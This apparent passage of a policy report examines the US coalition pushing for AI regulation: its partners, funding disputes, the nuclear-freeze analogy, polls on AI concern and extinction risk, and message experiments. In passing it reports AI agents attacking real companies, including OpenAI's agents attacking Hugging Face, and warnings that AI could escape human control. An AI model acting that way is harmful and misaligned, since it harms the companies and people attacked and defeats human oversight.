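| Parents' groups | Heat Initiative; bereaved parents such as Megan Garcia | Products that don't harm children | A child-safety law for chatbots |
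| Left populists | Guardrails Action, Irreplaceable | Less power for AI companies and a share of the wealth they create | Liability for harm, taxes and public control |
| Right populists | Steve Bannon, Humans First | Protection of American workers and families; an advantage over China | Export controls and visa restrictions |

Most of these offers would do nothing about superintelligence. Safety groups therefore have the most to lose if the alliance breaks up, because an opponent could settle with their partners one at a time. Cruz tried something similar in 2025, when he offered Blackburn exemptions for children and performers.

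### Where the partners part

Opposition to preemption united the partners in 2025 because Congress was offering nothing in return for suspending state laws. A federal law with real safety rules would be a harder choice. The FRONTIER Act, from Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan and California Republican Jay Obernolte, would apply rules like those of California and New York nationwide. It would create an emergency power to shut systems down but also permanently override state laws, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #179 Part 2*. He called the bill "a real attempt" but was reluctant to accept permanent preemption without a lot in return.

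Americans for Responsible Innovation had already run advertisements in Trahan's district urging her to drop preemption, with a focus on risks to children and civil rights (MacKenzie, *ARI Launches Massachusetts Ad Campaign Urging Rep. Trahan to Oppose Preemption*). The group also joined Public Citizen and Demand Progress, a progressive organisation, to collect more than 25,000 petitions against preemption (MacKenzie, *Coalition Petition Urges Democratic AI Commission to Oppose Preemption*). Someone who mainly fears extinction could reasonably give up every state chatbot law for a strong federal rule on frontier models, but a parent who had campaigned for one of those laws would be worse off.

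The partners' support for the bill also depends on how far they trust the federal government. The bill would put an under secretary of commerce in charge of enforcement, and Mowshowitz objects that if this official didn't want to enforce the law, nobody else could, including the states. Progressives have reason to worry about an official appointed under Trump, and conservatives who defend states' rights may object whoever is president. Yet a ban on superintelligence would probably need a powerful federal agency to enforce it, and Bannon's signature on the statement doesn't show that he would accept one.

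Partners also disagree on whether to regulate AI development or stop it. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other non-profits, including the child-safety group Heat Initiative, sued five AI companies in San Francisco. They asked the court to stop the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their current best, according to *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026). The plaintiffs argue that releasing systems the companies can't control breaks California's law on unfair competition. They cite the industry's own statements as evidence, including Anthropic's warning to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe.

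Public Citizen defends state regulation alongside Americans for Responsible Innovation while also asking a court for a halt. The two positions are consistent. However, a law that required companies to report on safety might satisfy Americans for Responsible Innovation but would not address Public Citizen's complaint.

Gold (2026) reports in *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions* that Humans First, a group on the right, has proposed an "America First AI Policy" with both measures. Schools Drop ICE, named after the federal immigration enforcement agency, is one of the partners in Irreplaceable's October walkout. The two groups might sign the same statement about superintelligence, but they could hardly agree on a platform that mentioned immigration.

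Opposition to data centres brings in many people who have never thought about extinction, including those angry about electricity bills. A company can satisfy some of them by paying for its own power or building elsewhere, but neither would make its models safer. Opposing construction could also divide the unions, since some of their members build data centres.

Money from AI companies causes another split. Some safety campaigners treat Anthropic as the most responsible developer, and it helps fund the campaign for regulation. Left populists protested outside the Nasdaq when Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026. Shaunna Thomas, who runs Guardrails Action, said that calling itself a public benefit corporation did not free Anthropic from pressure to make profits (Common Dreams, *'Stop the Tech Oligarchs'*). Her group had earlier threatened "active, mobilized opposition" to candidates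 who would not commit to safety regulation (Gold 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*). Campaigners who want Anthropic's support for a bill can work with those who want to reduce its power only while the bill does not require a choice between these aims.

### Who pays for the advocacy

Much of the money comes from a few wealthy donors. In 2021, the Future of Life Institute received cryptocurrency nominally worth more than $600 million from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. In February 2026, the institute launched Protect What's Human, an advertising campaign that began in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. It planned to spend up to $8 million (Hardin, 2026, *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*).

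The campaign's themes were family and work. Its endorsers included Megan Garcia, whose teenage son died by suicide after becoming attached to a chatbot (Combs 2026, *'Protect what's human'*). The institute donates to the publisher of Transformer, which disclosed the donations when it covered the superintelligence statement.

Critics call some of this advocacy astroturfing, meaning a sponsored campaign disguised as a spontaneous movement. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign* reports that the group Irreplaceable offered organisers $2,000 a week to help prepare student walkouts. Irreplaceable calls itself a "people-powered movement" but did not name its donors, and one of its strategists also worked for the Center for AI Safety. In London, the protest group Pull the Plug has an anonymous backer who works in the AI industry, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the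 plug*.

*How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, compares anti-AI campaigns with the oil industry's efforts to make people afraid of nuclear power. It argues that exaggerated fear of nuclear power led to millions of deaths from dirtier fuels, and that exaggerated fear of AI could also deprive people of its benefits. This argument depends on whether the fear is exaggerated, not on who funds the campaigns.

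Groups that pay organisers can still have sincere supporters, as trade unions and churches do. Better evidence of sincerity would be whether people join without extra advertising and whether members can change the demands. PauseAI, a confederation of groups in 17 countries, said its volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Sign-ups reached 681 in the week in September when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. The timing suggests that news drove most of that growth, though the figures are PauseAI's own and don't measure members' influence on its policy.

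The industry also funds advocacy. In late 2025, Build American AI, an offshoot of the super PAC Leading the Future, was preparing a multimillion-dollar campaign for federal regulation in place of state laws, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). A critic who rejects donor-funded advocacy in principle would have to object to both sides. The complaint about secrecy is harder to answer, because voters can't judge a donor's motives without knowing who the donor is, but Irreplaceable could address it by publishing a list of its donors.

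### Irreplaceable and the nuclear freeze

Veterans of the climate groups Sunrise Movement and 350.org launched Irreplaceable on 28 August 2026. It originally demanded "a say" (public decisions about how AI is used), "a stake" (a fair share of the gains) and "a slowdown" (a halt to systems that pose existential risks). By October it was leading a walkout to "freeze AI". KQED's *'Freeze AI Now'* (2026) covered the walkout's rally outside OpenAI's headquarters. In the week of 1 December, Irreplaceable launched a seven-figure campaign to halt all frontier development. Phil Aroneanu, the executive director, told AP that a pause would give Congress time to write good laws.

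Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* sets out a slow timetable. The group wants to build a base in 2026, assemble a coalition in 2027, press every candidate in 2028, and win federal legislation in 2029, with binding rules in force by 1 January 2030. That pace is realistic for a social movement, but the group's website also quotes an Anthropic researcher who puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. If he is right, much of the danger could come before the rules take effect.

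The historical model for these alliances is the nuclear freeze movement, which began in 1980 with a four-page proposal by the defence analyst Randall Forsberg. She called on the United States and the Soviet Union to jointly stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. That year, 59% of voters in three Massachusetts state senate districts backed a freeze, in places that Ronald Reagan carried. In June 1982 about a million people marched to Central Park in New York, and in 1983 the House passed a symbolic freeze resolution by 278 to 149, according to The Nation's *Freeze AI!*. Catholic bishops, retired admirals and labour unions joined the movement.

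The two governments never agreed to a freeze, but Irreplaceable writes on its website that after the march "Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink", which suggests that the march caused the retreat. Historians disagree about how much credit the movement deserves. Henry Maar, whose history of the movement The Nation follows, credits Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev with resisting their hawks, but concludes that public demand and antinuclear activism made the peace of the late 1980s possible. The political scientist Beth Fischer gives more weight to Reagan's own fear of nuclear war, which grew after the alarms of late 1983. These explanations overlap, because a freeze activist helped publicise *The Day After*, a film about nuclear war that left Reagan "greatly depressed".

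Conservatives have a harsher view of the freeze. Rothman (2026), in *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, revives the columnist Charles Krauthammer's verdict that it was "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity". Critics at the time argued that it would lock in Soviet advantages and give Moscow less reason to negotiate. Both superpowers later cut their arsenals far below the levels a freeze would have preserved. Maar's admirers can cite those cuts as the movement's legacy, while Krauthammer's admirers can cite them as proof that demanding a freeze was a mistake.

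The comparison is weakest on reciprocity. Forsberg asked both superpowers to stop, and she expected that to make the idea popular. Irreplaceable is asking Congress to act, but American law can't bind Chinese developers. To match Forsberg's offer, Irreplaceable would need an agreement with China and a way to check that both sides were keeping to it.

The freeze movement also stopped being bipartisan. Every major Democratic candidate for president endorsed the freeze in 1984, and Reagan then won 49 states, which made it look as if voters had rejected the freeze. Randy Kehler, who had first put the idea on a ballot, regretted allying with politicians who had joined mainly to oppose Reagan.

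Irreplaceable may be taking the same risk earlier. Its 18 partners for the October walkout include Public Citizen, the Women's March and National Nurses United, but none is recognisably conservative. It plans to ask every politician in 2028 to endorse its demands. If only Democrats agree, the Republicans who helped defeat the moratorium in 2025 may find a freeze much harder to support.

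## What polls say: wide concern, uncertain priority

Irreplaceable's plan to press every candidate in 2028 will work only if enough voters would hold a refusal against them, and polls seem to give conflicting evidence on whether they would. In the September 2026 AP-NORC poll, most Americans said that AI was developing "too fast". In the same month, the New York Times and Siena University asked roughly 1,500 voters which issue mattered most to their vote. Fewer than 1% named AI or data centres, according to Infobae's *¿Qué tan popular es la IA entre los votantes?* (2026), a Spanish version of the newspaper's report. Much of the difference comes from the questions asked.

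### How the question changes the answer

Pollsters tend to get high figures when they ask people whether they agree with a statement, because agreeing is easy and the statement itself suggests the worry. California Insider's *Survey reveals growing concerns about artificial intelligence* reports that 88% of participating readers agreed that AI development is outpacing our ability to control it. AP and NORC surveyed American adults and offered three answers about the pace of AI development. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 64% chose "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". Readers who volunteer for a poll about AI are probably more worried than most people, so wording can't explain the whole difference.

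Two April 2023 polls on pausing AI research make a fairer comparison. YouGov found 58–61% support, depending on the wording. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, surveyed 2,444 American adults online and found 51% support and 25% opposition. It wrote in its question that "some" technology leaders wanted a pause and others disagreed, while one YouGov version gave the number wanting a pause as more than 1,000. Rethink Priorities suggests that its more neutral wording may explain the lower support. But support was still 60% in a YouGov version that also included an opposing view, so differences between the samples may matter just as much.

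A single word in a poll question can also favour one side. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that in December 2025 eight in ten registered voters preferred "careful" development, to manage risks, over rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Few people will say they are against being careful. In June 2026 the communications firm Narrative Strategies offered a similar choice, but described the benefits of speed more generously and let people answer "not sure", and 68% supported moving carefully.

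Questions about worry can measure either how serious people think a danger is or how often they think about it. In the same Fox poll, 63% were extremely or very worried about AI, up 7 points from about 56% in 2023. When Rethink Priorities asked in April 2023 how much people worried about AI in their daily lives, fewer than 10% said "a lot" or more. Someone who considers AI dangerous but rarely thinks about it could truthfully report being very worried in the first poll and worrying little in the second.

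People who rate a list of issues can call all of them important. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (October 2026) found that 44% of registered voters called AI "very important" to their vote. That put it 11th of 16 issues, far behind the economy at 84%. The 16 percentages add up to 823, so the average voter called about eight issues "very important."

Suppose a woman is very worried about AI but even more worried about fourteen other things, from her rent to the war in Iran. She would still say that AI is moving too fast, and she might well call it very important to her vote, but she would not name it as her most important issue.

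AP overlooked this difference in its December report on Congress, writing that the public "overwhelmingly wants the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control". About eight in ten adults in the September poll did call that goal extremely or very important. But about as many said the same of protecting workers, and respondents did not have to choose between AI and other issues, such as health care.

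A new issue is less likely to come up in answers to open-ended questions, because people have to think of it themselves. In July, Pew Research Center asked voters which one issue they would most like candidates for Congress to discuss (*As the 2026 midterms approach economy is front and center*, 2026). Economic issues came first with 29%. AI was not among the leading answers, the smallest of which got 4%.

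### What the exit poll measured

In November's NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, but they could say the same of every issue on the list, so the figure alone doesn't show that AI was a priority. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that opposes broad AI regulation, notes that AI came last in several of NBC's exit polls, behind issues such as corruption and the cost of living.

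People are also unreliable judges of what influenced their own vote. A lifelong Democrat who would have voted for her party anyway can sincerely call AI crucial to her vote. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) reports an August survey of 1,000 adults, in which opponents of data centres were more likely to favour Democratic candidates, even after adjusting for party, ideology and demographics. This is somewhat better evidence than people's stated reasons, but it can't show that data centres changed any votes, because some people may have adopted their view from a candidate they already liked.

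The same exit poll found that two-thirds of voters expected AI to harm society more than help it, according to NDTV Profit. That question measures pessimism, and the level a poll finds depends partly on the answers it offers. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that in an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 57% of adults said AI was bad for society and 42% said it was good, leaving almost nobody in between. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March and found that 42% expected negative effects over the next decade and 17% expected positive ones, so about four in ten gave neither answer. Some of the difference may reflect a real change in opinion, since the summer's AI attacks came between the two polls.

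### Where the 19th place came from

After the midterms, the columnist James Poulos wrote in Blaze Media (2026) that AI and data centres had ranked "a distant 19th" among issues in a New York Times/Siena survey. He credited the observation to Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy official who founded the pro-technology group Chamber of Progress. Kovacevich has an interest in showing that voters don't mind AI much, but the poll results support his main point.

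The ranking most likely comes from the "most important issue" question in September. El País' *La influencia de la IA en las elecciones de Estados Unidos* reports that the "less than 1%" was 11 people out of more than 1,500, and places AI in a long list of secondary issues, alongside education and gun policy. So few people named each of these issues that a handful of different answers could have moved AI several places, so its exact rank means very little. The low share is well established, since sampling error alone would allow a true share of about 0.4% to 1.3%.

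Poulos does not say which Times/Siena survey he means. The September interviews ran from the 8th to the 13th, as Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay were making news. The Cato Institute dates the same finding to October, when the Times and Siena interviewed 3,494 voters. In that poll, 22% named the economy as the country's most important problem, 11% inflation and 10% immigration, according to Financial Express' *Democrats gain ground ahead of midterms*. If Cato has the date right, a month of warnings from AI researchers had hardly changed what voters put first.

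AI could come 19th only in a poll with a long list of issues. Gallup asked 1,057 registered voters about 11 issues between 1 and 19 October, and AI and data centres came 10th. Climate change came last, with 29% calling it extremely important, and about 40% said the same of immigration, according to UA.News' *Gallup names top concerns of US voters ahead of elections*. The figure for AI must therefore lie between 29% and about 40%. This is much higher than the 1% in the Times and Siena poll because Gallup's respondents could call several issues extremely important, while the Times and Siena allowed only one.

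An issue can matter politically even if few voters call it the most important. Few named education, but 62% told Pew that it was very important to their vote, and no party thinks it can ignore schools. Still, the share of voters who name AI suggests how much a politician risks by disappointing people on it. Senior congressional staff seemed to think the risk was small. In April 2026, only 6% of them expected AI or data centres to be among voters' top three issues, according to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026).

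### Data centres and AI safety are different issues

Some press coverage described the NBC question without mentioning AI. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, report the exit poll's figures, 23% "crucial" and 33% "major", as being about data centres alone. Like NBC, the Times and Siena combined AI and data centres when they asked about priority, and they asked nothing about AI safety.

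In separate poll questions, opposition to data centres is much firmer than concern about AI as an election issue. Pew found that 61% of voters disliked leaders who supported building data centres nearby and 8% liked them. In the September Times/Siena poll, 61% opposed building data centres for AI in the United States and 34% supported it, according to TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026).

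Opponents give mostly local reasons. In the Times/Siena poll, 32% of them mentioned water or the environment and 21% the effect on communities and their resources, while 18% (only about 11% of all voters) mentioned a general distrust or dislike of AI. In the August survey described in Talking Points Memo, 13% of respondents explaining their opposition in their own words expressed distrust of AI or the industry.

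These shares may understate AI's role. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reports that voters who think AI does more harm than good oppose local data centres, while those who think it helps society are more open to them. Someone who dislikes AI may bring up water at a council meeting because it is a more respectable complaint. But that dislike could come from fear of losing a job or disgust at fake videos, so it is weak evidence that they accept the extinction argument.

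### Extinction and bans

Answers about extinction depend heavily on whether the question asks what could happen or what is likely to happen soon. Four results from 2023 show the range:

| What people said about AI | Time limit | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It could threaten the existence of the human race | "Eventually" | about 75% |
| It is very or somewhat likely to cause extinction | None | 44% |
| It is at least moderately likely to cause extinction | 50 years | 22% |
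| It is at least moderately likely to cause extinction | 10 years | 9% |

Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported the first figure, which comes from a YouGov poll for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution. The second comes from YouGov's own April poll, and the other two come from Rethink Priorities. An advocate who wants a large number can get one by asking whether something could eventually happen, since that is hard to rule out.

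In the October 2026 ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, 33% of adults saw a "high risk" of human extinction from the growth of AI, the smallest share for any risk in the poll. Hacking of secure computer systems came first, at 73%, followed by the loss of many jobs, at 65%. Still, a third of adults is a large share for a danger that many experts regard as speculative. The result is compatible with Politico's finding that two in three see at least a "moderate" risk, which is a lower threshold.

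Polls on banning superintelligence call for more caution because campaigners for a ban have commissioned some of them. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), published by the Future of Life Institute, surveyed 2,000 adults. Interviews ended on 5 October 2025, the month the institute launched its call for a prohibition. The stated margin of error of 2.2 percentage points covers only chance in picking respondents, not the effect of the questions.

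A poll question about a ban should also offer a milder alternative. When the Times and Siena asked opponents of data centres what they wanted, 56% preferred limits and 38% a total ban. Opponents made up 61% of voters, so about 23% of all voters wanted a ban. A yes-or-no question might have found many more supporters of a ban. The same could be true of polls on banning superintelligence, and few respondents will understand that word as broadly as Sanders and Casar's bill defines it.

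### What has changed since 2019

Before ChatGPT, Americans did not think of AI as a danger on the scale of pandemics or nuclear war. *Additional data analysis results*, an appendix to a 2019 survey of 2,000 Americans, compares 15 global risks. Respondents gave harm from AI and from synthetic biology the same average likelihood, 45%, the lowest of the 15, and rated their impact almost equally. The spread of infectious disease scored higher on both measures, with a likelihood of 50%. Even before COVID-19, then, the public took natural outbreaks more seriously than the engineered organisms that biosecurity advocates warn about.

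In April 2023, Rethink Priorities asked people to pick the most likely cause of human extinction. Nuclear war was the most common answer, at 42%. Only 8% chose a pandemic and 4% chose AI, which also ranked below climate change and asteroids. Six weeks later, the Center for AI Safety published a statement comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war, which gave AI much more weight than the public did.

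Concern has grown since then, though the size of the increase varies by poll. Half of Americans told Pew in 2025 that they were more concerned than excited about AI, up 13 points since 2021, according to Daily Kos' *Where do people fit into an AI future?* (2025). Fox asked voters whether AI is good or bad for society and found much less change. The share calling it bad was 46% in April 2023 and 47% in June 2025, while the share calling it good rose five points.

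Comparisons between pollsters are riskier because the size of the trend depends on which earlier poll is the starting point. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities found that 48% expected more good than harm from AI, which makes the two-thirds who expected more harm in November 2026 look like a reversal. But early in 2023, Monmouth University had found only 9% expecting more good than harm, after describing AI as "computers that can think for themselves".

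### Has the partisan gap opened?

In the 2023 poll for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, Democrats and Republicans were equally likely to see AI as a possible threat to human existence. Rethink Priorities found no party difference in support for a pause. The parties were still close in June 2025, when Fox asked 1,003 registered voters whether AI was good or bad for society, according to the Bengali article *দু'বছর আগের তুলনায় আরও ভোটাররা এআই সমর্থন করে তবে আত্মবিশ্বাসের অভাব রয়েছে* from বং-সময় সংবাদ. By autumn 2026 their views clearly differed.

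| Poll | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox, June 2025 | AI is bad for society | 46% | 42% | বং-সময় সংবাদ |
| Narrative Strategies, June 2026 | The US should move carefully | 73% | 62% | Narrative Strategies |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | about 75% | about 50% | Los Angeles Times |
| Pew, October 2026 | AI is very important to my vote | 54% | 34% | Pew Research Center |
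| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | AI is bad for society | 63% | 47% | The Pulse of NH |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | High risk of human extinction | 40% | 24% | The Pulse of NH |

The partisan gap on whether AI is bad for society was 4 points in 2025 and 16 in 2026. One pollster surveyed voters and the other surveyed all adults, so the true change may be smaller. But every poll in the table points the same way. Trump may be part of the reason, since he called the warnings a "hoax" and many Republicans follow his lead. Democratic candidates also campaigned against data centres.

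Democrats and Republicans differ less over AI's priority than Pew's 20-point gap suggests. Democratic voters rated 12 of the 16 issues higher than Republicans did, perhaps because their party was out of power. AI ranked 9th among Democrats and 12th among Republicans. Republicans have not become enthusiastic about AI, as about half still think it is moving too fast.

Neither party had won voters' trust on AI by the summer. In a March 2026 NBC News poll, 20% of voters said Republicans were better at handling AI, 19% said Democrats were, and 33% said neither was good at it, according to The Greek Courier (2026). In July, 51% of adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that they agreed with neither party on AI policy. In the September Times/Siena poll, Republicans led by 42% to 40% on AI and data centres, but only 82% of voters chose either party, compared with 97% on immigration.

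By late October, Democrats led on AI by at least eight points in the next Times/Siena poll. The September poll had shown a near tie. Trump publicly rejected guardrails on AI the day after its interviews ended, which may have helped Democrats take the lead. If AI becomes a Democratic issue, the party has more reason to act on it, but the cause could stop being bipartisan, as the nuclear freeze did.

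Support for regulation still crosses party lines. In the Annenberg survey, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. But in a Fox poll from early 2026, 63% lacked confidence that the federal government could regulate AI properly (Bevan 2026, *To AI or Not To AI?*). Many voters must hold both views, so campaigners can't assume that people who want stricter rules will welcome a powerful new federal agency to enforce them.

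## What message experiments show about changing minds

Campaigners can't learn from polls whether their warnings work. Concern about AI rose between 2023 and 2026, but in the same period chatbots spread through schools and offices and AI agents attacked real companies, so campaigns may have had little to do with the rise. A survey experiment can separate the effect of a message from the effects of other events.

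### How a survey experiment works

Suppose a researcher recruits 2,000 people and randomly assigns half of them to read an article about extinction by AI. The other half, the control group, read nothing. Everyone then rates the danger of AI from 1 to 10. If the readers average 6.0 and the control group 5.6, the difference in means is 0.4. Because the assignment was random, the two groups should be alike in age, politics and everything else, apart from chance variation. If the difference in ratings is too large to be explained by chance, the article probably caused it.

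The margin of error shows how much of a difference between groups could be due to luck. It depends on the size of the groups and how widely people's answers vary. If the standard deviation, a common measure of that variation, is 2.5 points, the margin for two groups of 1,000 people is about 0.2 points. If the measured difference is 0.4, the true effect is then probably between 0.2 and 0.6. With only 100 people in each group, the margin would be about 0.7, and a difference of 0.4 could easily be luck.

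Researchers who measure many outcomes will find some differences by chance. At the usual 5% threshold, 100 tests of a message that has no effect would produce about five apparent successes. Careful researchers therefore preregister their studies by publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis before they collect data. They may also adjust their results for the number of tests.

### Does talk of extinction draw attention from present harms?

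Many critics of the extinction argument say it distracts from harm AI already does. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes this editorial.

Critics who call warnings about extinction a distraction point out that attention, money and legislative time are scarce. A committee that spends its afternoon on rogue superintelligence can't spend it on software that wrongly denies people loans or helps police arrest the wrong man. Biased software is already harming people, while extinction remains speculative. Companies may also prefer to discuss the future because rules for hypothetical systems cost them less than rules for the products they sell today.

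*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the charge that talk of extinction distracts from present harms into claims about cause and effect. Critics hold that such talk increases hype and investment, gives technology executives a prominent place in the debate, and lets companies frame public discussion around future risks. The charge holds only if these things happen, extinction talk causes them, and they take attention from present harms. The paper questions each step, noting for example that companies' recent communications show strong concern about immediate harms because those harms can damage their brands.

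The easiest part of the charge to test is whether people worry less about bias after reading about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in total, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June, all through Prolific, which pays people to answer surveys.

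Participants in three groups saw five headlines with short opening texts. The headlines were about existential threats for one group, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation for another, and the benefits of AI for the third. A control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

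The existential headlines made people take existential risk more seriously, raising their ratings of AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings differed from the control group's.

| Rating of immediate harms | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
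|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the rise of 0.18 in February remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of tests. They had preregistered 69 hypotheses, so without an adjustment they could expect three or four false positives. The fall of 0.42 in May supports the critics, and it narrowly missed significance after adjustment. But the larger June study repeated the question and found a rise small enough to be easily explained by chance. Judging by the reported p-values for June, any fall in the three ten-point ratings was probably no more than about 0.2 points. People who had just read about extinction still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

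This is good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make readers care less about bias. It is weaker evidence about priority, because participants could rate every danger highly, while newspapers have limited front-page space and committees have limited time.

The experiments also can't show how editors, legislators and funders respond. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on describing AI in human terms, concludes that the result weighs against distraction in individuals but leaves open its effects on agenda-setting, funding and regulatory attention. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. This could happen even if no reader changed her mind. For example, an editor with space for one AI story might choose one about extinction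 over one about a biased hiring tool, so readers wouldn't learn about the tool from that outlet.

Testing this would require counts of articles, hearings and grants on present harms before and after extinction entered the debate in 2023. Those counts alone would not show whether the extinction campaign had reduced attention to present harms. If they fell, interest in bias might have faded anyway, and even if they rose, they might have risen more without the campaign, because coverage of all AI topics has grown.

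### Fear, hope and support for regulation

Convincing people that AI is dangerous doesn't necessarily make them support a particular policy. A master's student at Oxford studied both effects in an experiment with 1,200 Americans, randomly divided into four groups of about 300. Three groups each read a different version of an article saying that powerful AI could cause catastrophe, through misuse or by getting out of control. The frightening version described only the risks, the hopeful one emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope. The fourth group, the control, read no article.

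The frightening article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hopeful one. On a seven-point scale of existential risk, 9% of those who read the frightening article chose "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. Given the size of the groups, this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Readers of the frightening article were also about a third as likely as the control group to answer "extremely low".

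All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. The hopeful article produced the highest average support, but the differences between the articles were not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that hope wins more support for regulation than fear does.

The student's further analysis suggests why hope might help. Readers who felt more afraid supported regulation more, but so did those who thought it would work, and readers found the frightening article less credible. These are correlations, because the student assigned articles at random but could not assign feelings. Readers who already distrusted AI companies, for example, might have been both easier to frighten and more likely to support regulation.

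The frightening article did most to increase support for a six-month pause in AI development. That makes sense, since people who support a new regulator need some confidence that it will work, while a pause may appeal to anyone who thinks continuing is dangerous. Campaigns for a pause and for a regulator may therefore need different messages. But the student wrote only one article of each kind, so some other difference between the texts could explain the results. The dissertation also tested many outcomes without firm hypotheses, and its author asked readers to interpret it cautiously.

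More recent evidence confirms that a strong warning can change beliefs quickly. Between January and May 2026, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, surveyed Americans before and after they read several pages about AI. Of the 815 people in the final sample, 97 read excerpts from three published articles on catastrophic risks and major harms to society. Their views shifted substantially on questions such as whether humans might lose control of AI. The others read neutral explanations, some of which described AI in human terms, such as saying that models "think". That wording had little or no effect. Campaigners who want to alarm people therefore seem to need to describe the danger rather than rely on humanlike language alone.

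The largest recent experiment on AI and politics concerns jobs. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Their preregistered experiment used three statements by a fictional politician about automation and AI. In the pessimistic one, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions and promised to protect workers. In the optimistic one, the politician predicted new jobs and higher productivity and promised to promote the technology. The third combined the two, and a control group read no statement.

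Even in the control group, which saw no message, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The pessimistic statement raised concern about job losses mostly among people who had been optimistic beforehand. People who already agree with a warning have less reason to change their views, so a campaign that mainly reaches its own supporters may change few minds.

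Support for intervention in general didn't lead to support for a clear programme, so legislators still wouldn't know which AI bill voters would back. All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly increased support for redistribution, so the warning alone can't explain that increase.

Groups that campaign against AI bias have also tested messages. The FrameWorks Institute, a non-profit that studies how to communicate about social issues, describes three survey experiments on a total of 7,867 American adults in *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026). Some participants read a short text about bias, while a control group read nothing. Some texts said AI amplifies society's biases, and others appealed to fairness, rights or the government's responsibility. Participants then answered questions about bias, policies such as independent audits and a right to sue AI companies,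 and whether society could solve the problem.

The institute published this account in May 2026 but ran the experiments between July 2022 and March 2023, so some participants answered before ChatGPT existed. The texts were all about understanding AI and its biases, so the results can't show whether messages about bias or extinction persuade people more. One experiment split 2,931 people between 12 messages and a control group, about 225 people per group. An experiment with groups of that size can detect a large effect but will often miss a small one.

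The institute's preliminary survey of 250 people suggests that the two kinds of campaign may conflict. Participants read one of five definitions of AI as a computer process for finding patterns in data, and 21% said afterwards that their understanding had changed. One of the two most effective definitions added that AI lacks awareness or consciousness. Someone who has learned to see AI as a pattern-finding tool may be less ready to believe that it could escape human control, even though an AI wouldn't need to be conscious to be dangerous. Nobody seems to have tested whether hearing one campaign's message weakens the other's.

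### Jobs and children first, extinction last

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans to compare 18 warnings about AI, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

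Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by messages about children, and messages about existential risk scored lowest. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. This fits with conservative support for biosecurity, though the test didn't separate engineered pathogens from other weapons.

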